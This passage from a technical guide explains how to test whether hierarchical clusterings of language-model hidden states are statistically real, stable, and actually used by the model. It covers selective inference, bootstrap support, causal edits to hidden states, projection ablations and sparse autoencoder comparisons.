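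A split can also be significant when there are no separate groups, because the test checks only whether the data follow a normal distribution. Suppose many hidden states are spread evenly around a circle. Dividing the circle in half gives a cluster index of 1 − 4/π² ≈ 0.59, while dividing a round normal cloud with the same variance gives 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.68. With enough states, this difference would make the circle's split significant.

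### Bootstrap support for branches

Another approach is to measure how often a branch reappears when the data change slightly. The program pvclust, by Suzuki and Shimodaira, samples the dimensions at random with replacement, so some appear several times and others not at all. It then rebuilds the tree from that sample, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The share of trees that contain a branch is that branch's bootstrap probability. A second score, the approximately unbiased p-value, corrects this share by also drawing larger and smaller samples of the dimensions.

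Resampling dimensions suits data with many features of similar importance, but hidden states often aren't like that. In a 768-dimensional model, each dimension is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If a branch depends on one dominant dimension alone, it appears in only about 63% of the trees, even if that dimension separates the groups clearly.

High support doesn't prove nesting either. Suppose 400 dimensions carry the difference between humans and animals equally, and 100 others carry the difference between singular and plural. This gives the 2 by 1 rectangle again. A sample of 500 dimensions will contain about 400 of the first kind, give or take 9, so almost every tree will put "boy" with "boys". Support for that branch will be close to 100% even though the features are crossed.

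Testing every branch also requires a correction for the number of tests, as *Nested partitions from hierarchical clustering statistical validation* notes. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 merges, so an uncorrected cutoff of 0.05 could produce about 50 false positives.

### Testing clusters on the data that produced them

Testing whether two branches have different means, for example with a t-test, is invalid because the clustering formed the branches by separating points that differ. Suppose we draw 100 numbers from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and split them in the middle. The lower half averages about −0.8 and the upper half about 0.8. With 50 numbers in each half, the standard error of the difference is 0.2, so the means are 8 standard errors apart and the p-value is about 10⁻¹⁵. A t-test that estimates the spread from within the halves would give about 13 standard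 errors.

In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) used 600 immune cells of one type to demonstrate the problem. Ward's linkage divided the cells into three clusters, and an ordinary test gave p < 10⁻³⁰⁷ for every pair of clusters.

Splitting the sample doesn't solve this. If a researcher clusters half the cells and assigns the other half to the nearest cluster, the assignment again depends on the values being tested. In the example with 100 numbers, new low values would go to the low cluster and new high values to the high one, so the two groups' means would differ as before.

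Gao and colleagues' correction compares the observed difference only with data sets that would have produced the same two clusters. It moves the clusters closer together or farther apart along the line between their means, and finds the distances at which the algorithm still returns them. Suppose that in our example it would do so whenever the means are at least 7.9 standard errors apart. The corrected p-value is then:

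P(at least 8) / P(at least 7.9) = (1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵) / (2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵) ≈ 0.45

A difference of 8 standard errors is unremarkable if the algorithm would have returned these clusters only when the difference was at least 7.9. After correcting for this, the p-values for the 600 immune cells were 0.20, 0.27 and 0.70. When Gao and colleagues mixed three real cell types, all three corrected p-values were below 10⁻²⁷.

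A high corrected p-value doesn't prove that two clusters are the same. In a tree based on the bill and flipper lengths of 107 penguins, one pair of clusters contained different species and looked far apart, but its corrected p-value was 0.07. The test had little power because the observed difference was barely large enough for the algorithm to return those clusters.

A low corrected p-value doesn't prove a gap between the clusters. The method treats each item as its own true mean plus random noise, and tests whether these true means have the same average in both clusters. If hidden states drift gradually with position in the text, the early and late halves have different averages. The test can then correctly reject equality even though the states form one continuous band.

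An ordinary test is still valid for groups defined without looking at the hidden states, such as parts of speech from a dictionary, as long as the observations are independent.

### Tokens from the same text

Most of these tests assume that items are independent, but tokens from one text share a topic, an author and often much of their context. This makes a sample of tokens less informative than its size suggests. With m tokens per text and a correlation of ρ between tokens of the same text, the variance of an average is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of:

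1 + (m − 1)ρ

If 1,000 tokens come from ten texts, 100 from each, and tokens from the same text have a correlation of 0.1, the variance of their average is 10.9 times what it would be if all the tokens were independent. The average is then only as precise as one from about 92 independent tokens, and a test that assumes 1,000 independent tokens uses a standard error 3.3 times too small.

Tokens from one text can also form their own branch, even in an untrained transformer. A test that compares the data with a single normal distribution could correctly find such a branch significant, although the branch may not reflect a category the model has learned.

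*Post-clustering Inference under Dependence* (González-Delgado, Deronzier and colleagues, 2023) extends Gao and colleagues' test to dependent observations and illustrates it with protein structures. The extended test covers several linkages as well as k-means, but it needs a description of how the observations depend on one another, which is hard to estimate for language. Taking one token from each text avoids most of this problem if there are enough texts. Otherwise, researchers can at least resample whole texts instead of single tokens when they check a branch.

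### Stability of the tree

A tree that changes completely with a new random seed or sample is not worth interpreting. A researcher can compare two trees with the same leaves by correlating their cophenetic distances.

In a recent example, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) clustered attribution methods rather than hidden states. They trained seven language models on each of five data sets and used six measures of similarity to compare the results of 12 methods for estimating which training documents influenced a model's output. They built a separate tree for each combination of measure, model and data set.

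Trees built with the same similarity measure from different models and data sets had an average correlation of 0.71 to 0.80. The correlation was about 0.57 to 0.70 between trees based on different measures of the same kind of similarity, and 0.02 to 0.30 when the measures captured different kinds. A tree can therefore be stable across models and still depend heavily on how the researcher defined similarity. This is a reason to compare trees of hidden states built with cosine and Euclidean distance, as well as trees from different random seeds.

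A single outlier can produce a high correlation. Suppose two trees have the same 12 leaves, and in both trees the same leaf joins the rest at height 10. Pairs of the other 11 leaves meet at an average height of 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the two trees arrange these leaves in unrelated ways. The correlation between the trees is 0.98, but removing the outlier would reduce it to about 0. In a language model, the first token of a text can be such an outlier.

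Instability can reveal an arbitrary tree, so stability is a useful check against noise and rings. If a new seed shifts the groups of months by one, so that they start in February instead of January, the correlation between the two trees is only 0.25, even though the ring has hardly changed. Stability is not a useful check against crossed features, because the tree of "boy", "boys", "cat" and "cats" will have the same shape every time as long as one feature varies more than the other.

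How much agreement means depends on what the researcher varies:

- **Seeds:** Models trained from different starting weights on the same text may agree because of the text. Agreement does make it less likely that the tree is an accident of one training run.
- **Layers:** Neighbouring layers in a transformer share most of the residual stream, so their trees should be similar anyway. Agreement between distant layers is more informative.
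- **Samples:** Token trees from two samples have different leaves, so they can't be compared pair by pair. A researcher can instead divide the texts in half, average each word's hidden states within each half, and compare the two trees of averages.
- **Linkages:** Agreement with single linkage counts for more than agreement among complete, average and Ward linkage, although chaining can make single linkage miss real groups.

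## Testing whether the model uses the groups

A group of hidden states can be real, stable and learned without affecting the model's output. Later parts of the model may use some differences between states and not others, and the distances in a tree don't show which ones they use.

The rectangle of "boy" (0, 0), "boys" (0, 1), "cat" (2, 0) and "cats" (2, 1), whose top split separates humans from animals, shows how this can happen. Suppose the model chooses the next verb form from the second number alone:

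score for "run" over "runs" = 4 × (second number) − 2

Adding (2, 0) to "boy" moves it from the human group to the animal group but leaves the score at −2, so the model still writes "runs". Adding (0, 1) raises the score to 2, and the model writes "run". The verb form depends only on the lower split, but the model might still use the top split for another prediction, such as whether "meowed" can follow.

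### Moving states between groups

Unlike an ordinary probe, causal probing, as *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) defines it, changes the hidden state and checks whether the model's next-token prediction changes. For one split in a dendrogram, the procedure could be:

1. Calculate the mean state of each branch from half of the words.
2. Take states from the other half, add the difference between the two means, and let the model continue from there.
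3. Check whether its predictions change in the way the grouping implies. A noun moved to the verb branch, for example, should make the words that follow verbs more likely.
4. Repeat with random directions of the same length, and check predictions that the split shouldn't affect.

The last step matters because a large enough change in any direction will disturb the output. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compares two models trained on images and text. A probe could read spatial information from the chosen layer in both models. Changing one direction had a selective effect of 33.2 percentage points in Chameleon-7B. In BAGEL, the effect was −7.3 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and removing 16 directions wasn't selective either. The paper suggests that BAGEL's spatial information is entangled with its general abilities.

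Hidden states can also contain information for a different purpose from the one a reader assumes. According to *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), states that reveal a later event in a story may reflect anticipation, or the information may just help with the current word. Either explanation could account for a cluster of states that precede the same event.

### Parents and children in four language models

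Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, tested interventions on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B using known hierarchies, such as Cairo, Egypt, Northern Africa, Africa. The data covered places, research topics, people, organisations and organisms. The researchers kept only the parent-child pairs that a model identified correctly in a multiple-choice question, so the results describe hierarchies the models had already learned.

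For each level of each hierarchy, they estimated a linear map from the child's hidden state to the parent's state at a later layer:

parent state ≈ W × (child state) + b

The map W measures how small changes in the child's state affect the parent's state, averaged over eight examples. Running W backwards from a parent such as "Japan" gives a direction v that represents "part of Japan" in the space of its children's states. Training and testing used different branches. For places, training used Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and testing used Asia and Africa.

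They report two scores. Accuracy is the share of children whose state has its largest inner product with the correct parent's direction. Causality is the share of successful edits. Each edit changed the child's state h at every layer:

h ← h + β |h| (v_new − v_old)

Here β sets the strength of the edit. An edit succeeded if the new parent became more probable than the old one. For example, the edit changed the model's answer for the baseball player Hank Aaron to "soccer player", but failed to change its answer for LeBron James to "tennis player".

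The table gives accuracy, then causality, for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Source of the direction | Places | Research topics | People | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's states | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.29 / 0.05 | 0.47 / 0.10 | 0.35 / 0.07 | 0.44 / 0.18 |
| Linear classifier | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.72 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.28 |
| Linear map | 0.68 / 0.67 | 0.52 / 0.35 | 0.89 / 0.65 | 0.93 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.57 |

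The first row is the most relevant to dendrograms, because the mean of a branch that matched a parent perfectly would be this average. Edits using these averages rarely changed the answer outside the domain of places, even though the linear maps show that the model uses these distinctions. The average includes everything the children have in common, whereas the map gives more weight to what affects the parent's state later on. A failed edit along a cluster's mean therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the cluster.

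The results above come from multiple-choice prompts, and the choice of prompt also made a large difference. With plain sentences such as "Osaka is part of", 24% to 72% of edits in Llama 3.1 8B succeeded using the averages, and 57% to 92% using the maps. In Qwen3 14B, the averages even did better than the maps for places (0.79 against 0.71) and organisms (0.54 against 0.47). That model's causality for people rose from 0.28 to 0.78 with the plain sentences, so the prompt explains at least part of its low causality in the main experiment. Sakata and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the model may not encode the relevant information linearly.

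The scores would be easier to interpret if one of the baselines were a random direction, because an edit that merely scrambled the model's answer could leave the new parent more probable than the old one about half the time. The comparison across domains partly makes up for this. When the researchers applied the map from one domain to another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality fell sharply and was close to zero for some pairs. The size of an edit alone therefore can't explain the successes. The result also shows that a direction can identify a category without controlling the model's answer.

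### Where the hierarchy is stored

Both scores were highest when the inverse map used about 150 to 250 dimensions. The numbers of dimensions chosen for the four models ranged from 128 to 256, or 4% to 5% of each hidden state. These dimensions overlapped less between domains than within a domain, so the models seem to store the hierarchy of places and the hierarchy of organisms in partly different directions.

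Sakata and colleagues also conclude that the hierarchies have a similar shape across domains. They grew a ball around every concept direction and recorded the radii at which groups of balls joined and loops appeared. The radii at which groups join contain the same information as the merge heights of a single-linkage tree. The distance between the records of two hierarchical domains was 1.88 on average, compared with 4.87 between those of a hierarchical domain and an ordinary set of nouns.

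This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the concept directions had passed through the inverse map and all had length 1, while the nouns' vectors came directly from the model. Distances among vectors of length 1 can't exceed 2, so the hierarchical domains might look alike partly because of this preparation. Vectors for flat categories, prepared the same way, would be a better baseline.

The method requires each child's parent and level in advance, so it can't discover a hierarchy as a clustering program might. It also starts from the hidden state of the parent's name, so it can't be used on a new branch in a dendrogram, which has no name. But its results don't have to be nested, so it can show contradictions in the model's states that a dendrogram can't. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's states placed the Chinese city of Leping in India at one level and in Eastern Asia at the next.

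The causality score covers one level at a time, so it doesn't test nesting either. A direct test would edit the hidden state for Osaka to change its country from Japan to Germany, then ask the model which continent Osaka is in. If the model's country and continent information is nested, the answer should change to Europe.

### Removing a cluster's direction

Researchers who explain predictions with clusters often test an explanation as Yu and colleagues did, by removing the cluster's direction from the state and measuring the change in confidence. The removal is an orthogonal projection:

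new state = h − (h · v / |v|²) v

Here v is the cluster's mean vector. They applied the projection to the state used to compute the model's answer. For hierarchical clustering, the table shows the change in confidence and the share of predictions that changed.

| Model | News topics (4 classes) | Film reviews (2 classes) | Toxic comments (2 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.748 / 88% | 0.502 / 51% | 0.480 / 51% |
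| RoBERTa | 0.722 / 83% | 0.484 / 35% | 0.481 / 48% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.026 / 35% | 0.041 / 32% | 0.080 / 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.196 / 19% | 0.063 / 6% | 0.167 / 16% |

BERT and RoBERTa were fine-tuned on each task, and their confidence changes by about as much as it would if all information about the input were erased. A classifier without that information would give each of four labels a probability of about 0.25, so a confidence near 1 would fall by about 0.75. With two labels, it would fall by about 0.5.

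The projection may have erased nearly everything in the state. If a state has a cosine of 0.98 with its cluster's mean, removing that direction leaves only a fifth of the state's length. Because of anisotropy, much of the removed part may be the component that all states share. The test would then show only that the model needs its last hidden state, not that this cluster explains the prediction.

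Two controls would help separate a cluster's own content from the component shared by all states. One is to remove the mean of a different cluster, or of all states, and see whether confidence falls as much. The other is to remove only the difference between the cluster's mean and the overall mean. Yu and colleagues compare three clustering methods with one another, which doesn't separate the two.

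For Llama and Qwen, the scores are far from the ceiling, so differences between methods are easier to interpret. The codebook gave the largest confidence change in five of these six cases. Hierarchical clustering did better than k-means on all three tasks for Llama, and the two were within 0.01 of each other for Qwen. The codebook's result is less straightforward because its vectors are averages of a separate encoder's outputs. The paper describes these outputs as close to the model's own space, but the projection treats the two spaces as identical.

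The two measures can also give conflicting results. For Llama on news topics, confidence changed by only 0.026 but 35% of predictions changed, presumably because competing labels had similar probabilities.

### Clustering interventions

Researchers can also find interventions that work and cluster those, instead of clustering states first and then testing the clusters. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) changed small sets of neurons (their term for individual numbers in the outputs of attention heads). They compared activations on texts with and without a concept, estimated which neurons would have the most effect, and then adjusted step by step which neurons to change and by how much.

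The interventions had large effects on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. Across three models and two groups of six tasks, average accuracy without examples in the prompt ranged from 0.01 to 0.28. Changing 64 neurons raised it to between 0.86 and 0.98.

For the clustering, Ernst and colleagues used interventions that make Gemma-2-9B write about a concept, each with 256 neurons. They kept 150 concepts that scored above 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2, which combines the presence of the concept, fluency and how well the text follows the instruction. The distance between two interventions was:

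1 − (neurons in both) / (neurons in at least one)

Two interventions that share 100 neurons and use 412 distinct neurons in total have a distance of 1 − 100/412 = 0.76. Average linkage and dynamic tree cutting grouped 135 of the concepts into 26 clusters and left 15 unassigned.

Many clusters have an obvious theme, such as one containing references to surveys, academic journals, data sets and research findings. But another combines sentence-ending punctuation with real estate, past-tense verbs, cities and hadron physics. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, a cluster about legal obligations also includes temperature measurements "and conditions in scientific contexts". The authors judged coherence by reading the clusters, so the result needs to be compared with a baseline from shuffled concepts.

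This tree has an advantage over a tree of states because each leaf is a change known to affect the model's writing. But two interventions that change the same neurons may not work the same way. The distance ignores the direction and size of each change, so two interventions that push the same neurons in opposite directions could count as identical. Some of the overlap also isn't specific to particular interventions, since 81 neurons appear in more than 80% of them.

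Shared vocabulary in the texts could explain some of the themes. Texts about journals and texts about surveys have many words in common, so they would activate similar neurons even if the model handled the two concepts separately. A tree built from word counts in those texts would show how much of the grouping comes from shared vocabulary. Repeating the search for the same concept would show how much two sets of neurons overlap when they differ only by chance.

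### Features with little variance

A tree of whole states has a more basic limit. Suppose each state is a sum of many features, each with its own direction dᵢ and a strength aᵢ:

h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

If the feature directions are perpendicular and have length 1, each feature contributes to the average squared distance between hidden states in proportion to its variance. The tree therefore mainly shows the features that vary most, even if the model's output barely depends on them.

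*Representation biases* (2025) describes networks trained to compute an easy feature and a hard feature of the same input, with a last layer that had to classify both in the same way. In the layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the hard one for only about 5%. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that the variance a feature accounts for also tends to depend on how common the feature is and when the network learns it.

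These percentages translate directly into distances. Let both features have two equally common values, and let the total variance be 100, with 50 from the easy feature, 5 from the hard one and 45 from everything else. Typical distances between two states are then:

| The two states differ in | Typical distance |
|---|---|
| neither feature | √90 ≈ 9.5 |
| the hard feature only | √110 ≈ 10.5 |
| the easy feature only | √290 ≈ 17.0 |
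| both features | √310 ≈ 17.6 |

The output depends on both features equally, but the easy one will dominate the top of the tree. The hard one adds only about 10% to the distance between states that are otherwise similar, so variation in the rest of the state can easily hide it. If the hard feature appears in the tree at all, it will appear twice, once under each value of the easy feature, because the features are crossed.

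Standardising each dimension of the hidden state doesn't reliably solve this, because a feature's direction can be spread over many dimensions. Interventions don't have the same bias, since a small shift along the right direction can change the model's answer.

### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder represents each state as a combination of a few features, with the aim of separating those features before anyone looks for groups. The state for a token of "queens" could activate features for royalty, women and plural nouns at once, whereas a dendrogram places that state at a single leaf.

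Ordinary sparse autoencoders treat features as an independent set, as *Tree SAE* (2026) points out, so they lose the hierarchy. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also describes feature splitting, in which one broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several narrow features in a larger one. This resembles cutting a tree lower down, except that the narrow features don't have to fit inside the broad one.

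Another problem is absorption. Ideally, a token of "apple" would activate both the "fruit" and "apple" features. But training penalises every active feature, so the penalty can be lower if the "apple" feature includes the fruit direction and "fruit" stays inactive. The "fruit" feature then covers all fruits except apples, and a reader who compares which tokens activate each feature would miss the hierarchy.

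The penalty can also remove the specific concepts. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculate when this happens. Let k related concepts be active in a state at once, each consisting of a shared direction of length 1 and its own part of length α, with all the parts perpendicular. If λ is the penalty per active feature, the two options cost:

- one feature per concept: λk, with no reconstruction error
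- the shared feature alone: λ + α²k, because it misses every concept's own part

The shared feature gives a lower loss than separate features when the penalty λ is greater than α²k/(k − 1). For apple, banana and pear with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. At λ = 0.5, the loss is 1.5 with separate features and 1.25 when the autoencoder represents only "fruit". In artificial data, Zhang and colleagues found that the switch to the shared feature came within 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings they tested.

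Some newer autoencoders are designed to preserve the levels of a hierarchy. Matryoshka autoencoders train small sets of features inside larger ones, and each set must reconstruct the state by itself. *Tree SAE* builds parent-child links into the features and reports more coherent parent-child pairs than earlier methods. When a design imposes a tree, we need separate evidence that the tree reflects structure in the model, as we do with a dendrogram.

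Yu and colleagues compared their codebook with sparse autoencoders by removing content from the last layer of Qwen3.5-2B. The table shows the change in confidence.

| Content removed | News topics | Film reviews | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the codebook cluster | 0.444 | 0.296 | 0.304 |
| Strongest autoencoder feature | 0.030 | 0.043 | 0.103 |
| Five strongest features | 0.207 | 0.062 | 0.327 |

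The cluster direction usually had a larger effect than a single feature, but that doesn't make it a better explanation. A single feature is meant to be narrow, while the cluster direction may again include the component that all states share. The ranking also depends on the model. In Gemma-3-4B, removing the strongest feature changed confidence on news topics by 0.197, slightly more than the 0.180 for the codebook.

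Interventions are also needed to test whether the model uses autoencoder features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ranked features by how much a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's output was to them. Switching off features that ranked high on both lists flipped the output far more than switching off the same number of random features or features important only to the probe. The direction between two branches of a dendrogram probably also mixes features that affect the output with features that matter only to a probe. A researcher could break that direction down into autoencoder features and switch them off separately to find which part of the difference between the branches affects the output.
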